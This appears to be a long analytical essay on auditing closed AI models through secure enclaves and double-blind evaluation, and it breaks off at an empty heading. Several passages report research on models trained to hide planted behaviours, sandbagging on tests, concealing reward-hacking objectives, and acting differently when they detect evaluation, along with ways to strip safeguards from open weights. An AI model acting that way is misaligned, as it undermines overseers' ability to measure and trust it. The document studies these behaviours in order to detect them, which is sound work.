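# Auditing closed AI models through confidential computing: can many outside auditors supply the transparency of open models?

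## Closed models, outside auditors and secure enclaves

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted in a computer's memory while the computer works on it. AI governance researchers have proposed it as a way for outsiders to examine AI models that companies keep secret. An auditor sends a test into a sealed part of a computer, and the company sends in its model. The test runs there, and only the result that both sides agreed to release comes out, so the auditor can test the model without holding a copy of it or showing the company the test.

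Many of the most capable models are secret in this sense, so anyone who wants to check one has to ask its owner. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download and study. Under a more ambitious version of the proposal, many independent auditors would each have confidential-computing access to the secret models, and together they could give the public most of what it now gets from the downloadable ones.

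### Model weights and why companies guard them

A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model produces good outputs. The program that uses the weights to compute outputs is short by comparison. Most of the expense is in training, and someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for it, though they still need computers to run the model.

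Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that such a file is both information, which people can read, copy and pass on, and a tool, which does work when run on the right machine. That makes partial disclosure awkward. A government can reveal how many warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret, but Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show how badly partial disclosure works with models. Its builders worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The release couldn't generate text on its own, but users who found a substitute for the missing code online had a working chatbot.

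A closed model is one whose weights the owner keeps secret. Outsiders can use it only through a service the owner controls, usually a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, even if the owner doesn't publish the training data and code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division into open and closed a dangerous oversimplification that the debate inherited from open-source software. They have a point, since a company can publish some components of a system and withhold others. The weights are still a useful dividing line, because nobody can take them back after publication.

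Owners have several reasons for secrecy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They describe companies that fear losing the value of their research spending to a leak or to reverse engineering, and that expect both criminals and states to try to exploit any outsider's access. Shevlane adds that secrecy also serves safety, because someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone, and the developer cannot revoke the copy. These concerns are real, but they also suit companies that would rather avoid outside scrutiny. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021,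 claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

### Who audits closed models today, and how they get in

A few organisations do most of the outside testing. METR measures, among other things, how well AI systems carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A third non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), works on how auditing should be done. Irregular, a commercial firm, tests models' cybersecurity capabilities. Government bodies also test models. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers, although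 its mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of outside auditors' working conditions, as of around the end of 2025. Brundage works at AVERI and several of his co-authors work for other auditors, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they also know the arrangements firsthand. They write that most auditors get little more than API access, often through the same API that ordinary customers use. Auditors with better access negotiate a different confidential contract with the model's owner each time. They rarely get more than a few weeks for testing, and often only days. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models,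 Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

An auditor who uses an API also cannot tell which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load swap in weaker or compressed versions of a model without telling anyone, and that updates during a test invalidate the results so far. The owner can also read the auditor's questions. Companies often won't promise not to train on them, and a model trained on a test's questions will do well on it whatever its real abilities.

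Outside auditors now have more access to closed models, though they started with little. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. It could not retrain GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released. By contrast, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working that a model writes out before it answers. That was a pilot, and all four companies took part voluntarily. Embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors working inside a company, have even more access, close to that of an employee.

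### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors classify access by how much of the model's inner workings they can see. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Suppose she asks the model a few hundred biology questions and grades the answers. When the model gets one wrong, she cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

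With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal signals, commonly the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. If the model wrote a wrong answer, for example, she might see that it gave the right one a probability of 40 per cent, which the text alone would not show.

White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights and all its internal signals, including the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (how the result would shift if each weight changed slightly). She can then retrain the model by a method of her own design and see whether dormant knowledge of pathogens surfaces.

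Researchers define these levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues say an ordinary grey-box auditor cannot do this. Charnock and colleagues classify reading the chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. A reader told that an auditor "had grey-box access" therefore still needs a list of what the auditor could actually do.

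Casper and colleagues describe two further kinds of access. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy the weights. In their table of auditing techniques, it permits everything that full white-box access does except copying. If a company could offer this, an auditor would lose very little by not having the weights. However, the table shows only what is possible in principle, and the signals an auditor receives can leak information about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

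### What a secure enclave does: the two millionaires

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an encryption engine that encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the operating system.

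An enclave is not much use unless people elsewhere can find out what it is running. Attestation lets them do this through a statement that identifies the software inside and is signed with a key built into the chip.

An old puzzle shows how the two fit together. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, and neither is willing to tell anyone how much they have. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed it in 1982 and solved it with cryptography alone. With an enclave the solution goes like this:

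1. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, prints the name of whoever entered the larger one, and erases both. Each of them reads the program.
2. They rent a machine with an enclave and load the program into it. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it.
3. Each of them checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the program they read. If somebody has substituted a version that also emails out the balances, the fingerprint differs and they stop.
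4. Each encrypts their balance so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and sends it in.
5. The program prints a name, and the enclave shuts down.

Neither millionaire has seen the other's balance, and the company that owns the machine has seen neither. But the millionaires have still had to trust the maker of the chip and whoever runs the service that checks the signature.

The puzzle also shows the limits of an enclave. It cannot check whether the balances are true, so a millionaire who enters a false figure gets a false result with a valid attestation. The answer also reveals information. A man with $300 million who learns that the other is richer knows that she has more than $300 million. If the program let him run it again with a different figure each time, he could enter $500 million, then $250 million or $750 million depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Thirty runs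 would determine any balance below a billion to the dollar. The encryption would work every time without preventing this, so her protection is the limit on runs that the two of them wrote into the program.

In an audit, a company's weights take the place of one balance and an auditor's secret test questions take the place of the other. The program runs the questions through the model and prints a score. This is a double-blind evaluation, in which the auditor cannot see the weights and the model owner cannot see the test.

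### From structured transparency to enclaves on graphics processors

The idea came from privacy research, well before anyone could have run a large model this way. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) observed that people tend to think they must choose between using sensitive information and protecting it. They used the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that avoid this choice by setting in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Examples include a secret ballot and a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

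Trask and colleagues named three obstacles, and all three apply to closed models. The copy problem is that people lose control over information once they share it, which is why companies will not hand out weights. The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact without revealing others. Someone who proves their age with a driving licence, for example, also reveals their address. An auditor who wants to know one thing about a model has the same problem if the only way to learn it is to receive the whole model. The usual remedy for both is a trusted third party, but this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party now knows everything and somebody has to watch it. The paper describes secure enclaves as one tool among several, alongside purely cryptographic methods, some of which need very heavy computation even for simple tasks. Trask and colleagues did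 not think any tool would ever truly solve the copy problem, but they expected tools to limit the harm in combination with law and social rules.

Two years later, Shevlane's structured access extended the idea from information to tools. A developer can let people use a model while withholding what they would need to rebuild it, as OpenAI was then doing with GPT-3 through an API. Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse by customers, but he suggested in passing that academics could test the internals of a private model in the same way. Structured access does not hide users' activity from the developer. Shevlane counts the ability to monitor use as an advantage, but it is a drawback for an auditor who needs to keep a test secret.

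Enclaves could hide both sides' secrets, but at first they existed only on ordinary processors. ARM introduced its version in 2004 and Intel followed in 2015. Large models run on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100 was the first of these to support confidential computing, and by 2023 Microsoft and others had begun to build cloud services around it, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Their organisation, the non-profit OpenMined, tried out a double-blind evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. In 2026 it claimed, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, to have done the first one on a proprietary, frontier-class model.

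### The case for many auditors, and the permission they need

Supporters can make a strong case for auditing closed models in secure enclaves. Researchers download open-weight models to test them, look inside them, and retrain them to see what changes. Much of the danger of open weights arises because criminals can download them too. If an enclave let researchers do the same work on a closed model, the public could have the findings without copies of the model being released. Researchers might even be better off than with a download, because they could examine a model before its release, alongside training records that an open-weight publisher is free to withhold. If enough people with different skills and suspicions had this access, a closed model would face something like the outside scrutiny that an open one receives.

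*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) concludes that owners can no longer cite privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* goes further and suggests that companies share control of a model with a representative group of stakeholders, who would weigh each use of it.

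Beers and Toner's conclusion went further than their evidence supported. Their article describes OpenMined's software, and the enclave trial they rely on used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions. They write that scaling to the largest models would take significant engineering but that the foundational research was done. The people who ran the trial were more cautious. They listed an open problem, which was that the timing of signals between many linked processors could leak facts about the model.

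Even with perfect hardware, a harder problem would remain. Beers and Toner acknowledge that, in the deployments they describe, the owner could approve or deny every research question. They want legislation as a backstop for important research that an owner would rather decline. A law could move the decision to a regulator, or a company could hand it to a panel, but someone would still have to approve what the auditor is about to do. The millionaires were safe because they both agreed on the program before it ran, and an enclave protects a company's weights in the same way.

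People don't need anyone's approval to work with downloaded weights. Whether the proposal can succeed therefore depends on how much of the value of open models comes from findings that an auditor with permission could also have reached, and how much exists only because no one needed permission.

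## What outsiders can do with an open-weight model, and what audits would have to supply

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 misbehaving versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to compare auditing methods. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit to it. An automated auditor investigated every version, sometimes with tools that read the activations. The team then released the altered models and the code so that others could repeat the work. Meta did not have to approve the research question, the training or the publication.

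The transparency of open models usually means at least seven abilities, and the project drew on most of them. Someone who has the weights can run any test in private, read the activations, fine-tune the model (retrain it on their own data), keep a fixed copy for years, repeat another person's result, choose their own question, and publish without permission. Audits of a closed model would have to supply each ability separately, and an enclave helps much more with some than with others.

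### Three access levels and seven abilities

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale for describing what an outside evaluator gets. It combines access to the model, information from the owner, and time. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the owner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, safety filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, how the safeguards work and perform, brief assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
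| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Detailed methods of the internal tests, more of the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), direct access to the safety filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on which staff can use the model | More than 20 business days |

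Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of access in the EU's Code of Practice, and they think companies could offer AL2 now. Even AL1 would improve things for an evaluator who gets a week. They call AL3 experimental and wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

The table below sets the seven abilities against what an enclave could do in principle, with the lowest access level that includes each one.

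| Ability | What an enclave could supply | What would be lost | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run any test in private | The owner sees neither the questions nor the answers | Someone must still approve the program, and the owner learns that a test took place | AL1 for queries; no level promises privacy |
| Read activations | A program inside can read every number the model computes | Raw activations can give away the weights, so only agreed summaries come out, and it is harder to browse without a plan | AL3 |
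| Fine-tune | The auditor can retrain a copy that never leaves the enclave | Other researchers cannot download the altered model and study it | AL2 with the auditor's data; AL3 with a custom loss function |
| Keep a fixed copy for years | A fingerprint of the weights can show that the model is unchanged | The owner can stop hosting the model unless a contract or a law prevents it | None |
| Repeat another person's result | A second auditor can run the same program on the same model | Anyone who doubts the result needs access too, and the owner must have kept the model | None |
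| Choose one's own question | Nothing, since the enclave enforces whatever the parties agreed | Questions that the owner, or whoever decides in its place, would refuse | None |
| Publish without leave | The program can send an agreed result straight to the public | Findings that nobody foresaw when they wrote the agreement | None |

The access levels specify how far an auditor can see into a model, but little about the auditor's independence. Charnock and colleagues call stable access to the same model important for replication, but include it in none of the levels. A company could provide everything in AL3 and still veto the auditor's questions, forbid publication and retire the model two months later.

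An enclave would also help with some of these uses more than others. It could help a lot with private testing, reading activations and fine-tuning, because a program can do all three. Keeping a copy and repeating a result depend on the owner continuing to host the model. The hardware can prove that the model hasn't changed since last year, but it can't make anyone run it. Outsiders would still need permission to choose their own questions and to publish.

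### What a download leaves out

A developer that releases a model's weights can still withhold the training data and code, the filters and instructions that surround the model in its own product, and all records of how the developer made its decisions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sets out a scheme for investigating incidents. It defines white-box access as having the weights together with the training data and pipeline that produced them, so someone who has only downloaded Llama does not have it. The scheme treats usage logs, the instructions in force and the record of an AI agent's actions as a separate body of evidence, which the company that deployed the model usually holds. If an agent deleted a firm's database, the weights alone would not show what somebody had told it to do.

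Training data are probably the most valuable missing item. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used public datasets and found hateful, sexual and child abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor with the data can also check whether someone planted harmful examples in them or whether the model was trained on test questions. AL3 includes a breakdown of the datasets, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that owners could also let auditors query the datasets under controls. As of January 2026, though, they could find no leading company that had disclosed more than the AL1 outline.

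Auditors have seen more of the systems around closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details such as known vulnerabilities. This matters because the software around a model affects what it can do. Charnock and colleagues note that scaffolding, which lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, can change performance considerably while the weights stay the same. A person who downloads a model has to build this software and learns nothing about the safeguards in the developer's own product.

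The owner's internal conduct is the hardest of these to see from outside. Some companies report only the results they got with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone broke the safeguards. An auditor who could read the full internal reports would notice this. In practice, auditors have had less information. In one case, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

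Audits could therefore reveal more than downloading the model would in some respects. But the company would supply the evidence about itself, and an enclave cannot detect omissions from that evidence.

### What training data and retraining add to an audit

Casper and colleagues made the first full case against audits that rely on black-box access alone. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor who only asks questions can find failures but cannot rule them out. They give the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. A black-box auditor can tell the model that she is conservative, then that she is liberal, and compare the answers. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can train a simple classifier to guess from them which of the two she said. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't holding the information it would need to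 pander to her, which is much better evidence than a few dozen matching answers.

They also point out that gradients let an auditor search for harmful inputs systematically, and that fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden. Their paper surveys what these techniques can do but does not measure whether auditors who have them reach better conclusions. Later researchers who tested this got mixed results.

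In an early test by Marks and colleagues in 2025, one group trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to data failed. The test supports access to training data at least as strongly as it supports white-box access, for which people often cite it. The publisher of an open-weight model can withhold its training data. With only four teams, the test cannot settle how much each kind of access contributed.

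Retraining helped in a harder game, though the result needs careful interpretation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied models that hide their abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by questioning the models and reading their activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

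Two out of five is still worse than guessing. However, retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that had been hiding it. Retraining failed as a way to identify those models because it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing. It is still useful to someone who only needs to know how much a model could help with a dangerous task, since the score after retraining is closer to what the model can really do. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which hide their abilities for reasons of their own might resist retraining better than models trained to hide them.

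An auditor who retrains a closed model may learn something about what a determined customer could get out of it, even though customers cannot change the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It found that the success of some attacks that altered models' weights or activations correlated with the success of separate attacks that used ordinary inputs.

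### Whether it helps to read a model's internals

The evidence that reading activations helps auditors is weaker than one might expect. In AuditBench, the automated auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each altered model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. It named the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool was black-box, so it did not read activations. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the altered model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

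White-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence or chased false leads from noisy tools. In one case, a tool's output pointed directly to competitive programming problems, where the model was cheating on its tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

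Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reached a similar ranking. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying any knowledge of it. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it. White-box tools also helped, but less.

The winning methods need control over the exact text that the model receives, including parts of the conversation that a chat service normally fills in itself. Cywiński and colleagues count this as black-box access but note that it goes beyond what a standard API offers, so these results don't show that a standard API is enough for an audit. The auditor of a closed model has to ask the company for this control, which anyone who downloads an open model has automatically.

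White-box tools may also have looked worse than they are because auditors could get the models to reveal what they were looking for through questioning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what the tools contribute from what the models disclose. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the ten facts in each question. Some models also learned to explain their real rule, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation at all. An automated auditor saw ten answers from a model and had to predict the rest.

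When the explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the answer, improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known tools gave no reliable benefit, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can label.

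Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any such tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier answers, the explanation and the new question. Then, for an auditor who makes the best possible use of everything:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

If the model has already explained itself fully and honestly, I is zero and the tool adds nothing, however impressive its output looks. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gain, and a real auditor may fall well short of it.

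A tool's value also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in medical models and had an agent try to identify them. All three white-box tools helped with racial bias, but steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs) lowered the agent's score on age bias by 0.21.

All of these experiments used automated auditors, and most used small models with planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools. They also say that planted faults may leave clearer traces inside a model than faults that arise on their own. If so, even the modest gains measured from white-box tools would overstate their benefit. I would not put much weight on any single percentage, but the results suggest that access to a model's activations is not enough to make an audit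 thorough.

Readers of an audit report may also struggle to tell whether its internal evidence supports its claims. For *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write reports on passages of AI policy, sometimes with evidence from inside a second model. Reports with only internal evidence added cited about ten items each, while reports with notes on the passage cited about four. But reviewers gave the first group a lower score for tying claims to the passage, 3.25 out of 5 against 4.52. Yoo also supplied internal evidence from a different case for 60 reports. Of these, 39 were largely right about the policy but relied heavily on the irrelevant evidence, and only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The writer was a small model and the task was not an audit of a model's abilities, so the numbers won't apply directly to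 such audits. Still, anyone who doubts a claim about an open model's activations can rerun the tool, while the reader of a report on a closed model has to trust the auditor or find another one with access.

### Models that notice they are being tested

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the system behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators can no longer assume this, because recent models often detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

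Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed passages suggesting that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in a separate experiment, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Reasoning about being tested therefore affected the evaluation results.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of this recognition at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the written reasoning. An evaluator who could read only the text would have missed most of these cases.

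Apollo Research draws three recommendations from this. Outside evaluators should at least have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of tests by steering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should have whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

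Apollo Research sells evaluations and would benefit from all three recommendations. The o3 experiment also required control over the model's written reasoning but no view of its activations, so it needed less than full white-box access. The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's figures, which outsiders cannot check without the access Apollo Research is asking for. I find the third recommendation the most persuasive because it does not depend on settling which tools work best. If a company considers a method worth using before it releases a model, I see little reason why an outside evaluator should have to do without it.

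### The case for and against publishing weights

Developers usually give misuse as their reason for keeping weights secret, and *TamperBench* (2026) describes how cheaper methods have enabled more people to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences over the past several years. The developers of leading closed models have warned that their systems may be crossing dangerous capability thresholds. A mistaken decision to release a model openly is also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies. If someone discovers after a year that a closed model can help to make a pathogen, its owner can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

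Researchers benefit from the same permanence, because they can keep a fixed copy that the developer cannot take away. But when a model can be downloaded, criminals can keep a copy too. With an enclave, the owner could withdraw a dangerous model from its customers and still host an encrypted copy for auditors. Auditors could count on that access only if something obliged the owner to maintain it.

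The argument against releasing a model's weights is strong if the model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can do, and much weaker if it is well behind the best models already in circulation. TamperBench puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones, so supporters of release can say that keeping weights secret merely delays the danger. Their opponents can answer that several months is useful time to prepare defences, and that the gap stays short only while some developers keep publishing theirs.

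Auditing also depends on open weights. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues worked with Llama, Zhong and colleagues with Google's open-weight Gemma, and Cywiński and colleagues with both. They had to plant faults in models, which no owner is likely to allow in a product, and most of them released the altered models so that others could test new tools on them. Casper and colleagues add that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first developing them on an open model. The most capable models need not be open for this work, but the open ones must resemble the closed ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their tools might perform differently on a model other than Llama. If developers stopped publishing capable models, auditors would have to practise on ageing ones or ask owners for access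 to practise as well as to audit.

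## Running one audit in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Anyone can test a downloaded model without telling its developer, but the auditor of a closed model has to negotiate with the developer first. Each side wants information that the other has good reason to withhold. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

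### What each side guards and what it needs to know

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Take everything the model owner knows. Some of it the owner wants to keep from the auditor; call that P(owner). Some of it the auditor needs for her evaluation; call that R(auditor). In the same way, P(auditor) is what the auditor wants to hide, and R(owner) is what the owner needs to learn from her. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

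P(owner) ∩ R(auditor) ≠ ∅ and P(auditor) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

"Information" here includes files such as weights and datasets, knowledge of what the other side is doing, and assurances, such as proof that a model is the version its owner claims. The table lists the main items that Bucknall and colleagues discuss.

| Information | Why its holder guards it | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations (owner) | Training is very expensive, and a thief gets the whole model | Auditors can find failures faster and look for their causes |
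| Architecture and training methods (owner) | Competitors could copy the improvements | They help an auditor explain odd behaviour |
| Training data (owner) | They cost a lot to assemble and may contain personal or copyrighted material | An auditor can check whether the model worked something out or had seen it before |
| The exact version, and versions without safeguards (owner) | The owner may gain from having one version tested and selling another, and a version without safeguards could do harm | A result applies only to the version tested, and safeguards hide what a model can do |
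| Test questions (auditor) | A model trained on them would score well regardless, and some contain dangerous information | The owner wants to know that the auditor is keeping to agreed limits |
| Methods and scoring (auditor) | The owner could tune the model to the measure | The owner wants the same assurance, and might be able to improve the test |

Access to training data is one of the harder items to settle. An auditor who cannot search the data cannot tell whether a model learned from examples similar to its output. For instance, people took GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code, as a sign of reasoning, but the model may have learned from examples like those on a web page that collects TikZ drawings of animals.

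Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show why an auditor might hide her method as well as her questions. Software in the cars used steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect official emissions tests, and adjusted the emission controls during them. Volkswagen might not have managed this if it had known less about how the test worked. An AI company could do something similar more easily, because it runs the model itself and usually knows when an outsider is testing it.

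An auditor who wants to know what is in the training data needs the data, or at least answers to queries about them. But an honest owner wants to see the test mainly because watching the auditor work is the easiest way to make sure she stays within agreed limits and protects what she receives. If the owner could get that assurance another way, the auditor could keep her questions secret.

Contracts don't quite provide this. Some companies promise certain customers that they won't retain any data, but an auditor can't verify that they keep the promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore never send their fully private puzzles through a company's API. They test closed models on a "semi-private" set and accept that it might leak. They have some reason to be careful, since *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that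 found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

Letting the owner watch could still improve an audit. After METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give auditors more information about the model and let them rediscover some of what the owner knows, because this makes the results more independent. That seems right when other people will rely on the verdict. A company that only wants help finding faults before a release may do better to work alongside the auditor.

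### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that runs on PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on files the user cannot see. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret questions about chemical weapons and a company has a closed model.

1. Each side provides a mock version of what it will bring. The company's mock model accepts text and returns text in the right format, but its weights are made up. The auditor's mock test contains invented questions. She writes her program and fixes its bugs using the mock model. If both sides use a standard interface, they can skip this step.
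2. One side rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud provider, starts it and pays for it. As host, it gains a single privilege, which is the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and compares this with the fingerprint it expected. If they differ, it goes no further.
4. Each side encrypts its secrets for this enclave alone and uploads them. The company sends the weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor sends her questions and her grading code.
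5. Each side reads the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and tells the enclave whether it approves. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model.
7. It sends the result to whichever recipients the two sides chose when they submitted the code.
8. The enclave shuts down. The chip destroys the key that encrypted its memory, so nobody can recover what was in it.

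A company that hosts the enclave can stop an audit it regrets allowing, although it cannot see how well the model is doing. The auditor's privacy also depends on who receives the results. A company that received the model's full answers could guess many of the questions from them, but it would learn much less from a single score.

The order of steps 4 and 5 can also change. In OpenMined's 2024 test, both sides approved the code before they sent any weights or questions. This order is more cautious because a side that rejects the other's code has not yet sent anything.

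If the procedure works, the auditor's test stays secret, so she can put the same 500 questions to the company's next model and compare the scores. Reusing the questions would be risky if she had sent them through the company's API, where the company could see them.

### Approving code that neither side can fully read

The two millionaires could read the whole program before using it, because their balances were the only secrets. In an audit, the code may be secret too, because the code that runs the model reveals its architecture and the code that grades the answers reveals what the auditor is looking for. But neither side should approve code it cannot read, because that code might leak the weights or the questions.

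Trask and colleagues solve this by letting the company black out the lines of code it wants to hide, as long as those lines call only functions on an agreed list. The list leaves out any function that communicates over a network or writes data somewhere the data could leave from. Even when a model's design is original, its code can consist entirely of calls to functions in public libraries such as PyTorch, many of which do simple arithmetic on arrays of numbers. A function that adds two arrays cannot open a network connection, and calling many such functions in a secret order cannot open one either.

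A program called syft-restrict checks the company's hidden lines of code against a list of permitted calls. The auditor receives the code without those lines, along with an attestation that they contain only permitted calls. She doesn't learn the model's architecture, but she knows that the hidden lines cannot leak her questions. She can hide parts of her grading code from the company in the same way.

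This check limits where data can go, but hidden code that passes it could still bias the test. For example, a company could use ordinary arithmetic on the activations to make its model more cautious whenever a question mentioned explosives. An auditor who suspected this could ask to see more of the code. She could also choose some questions she didn't mind revealing, put them to both the enclave and the public product, and compare the answers.

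The check also works only if the company's code consists of public functions. In the 2026 pilot it did not, so the auditor, AVERI, accepted some code it could not inspect.

### The 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK institute

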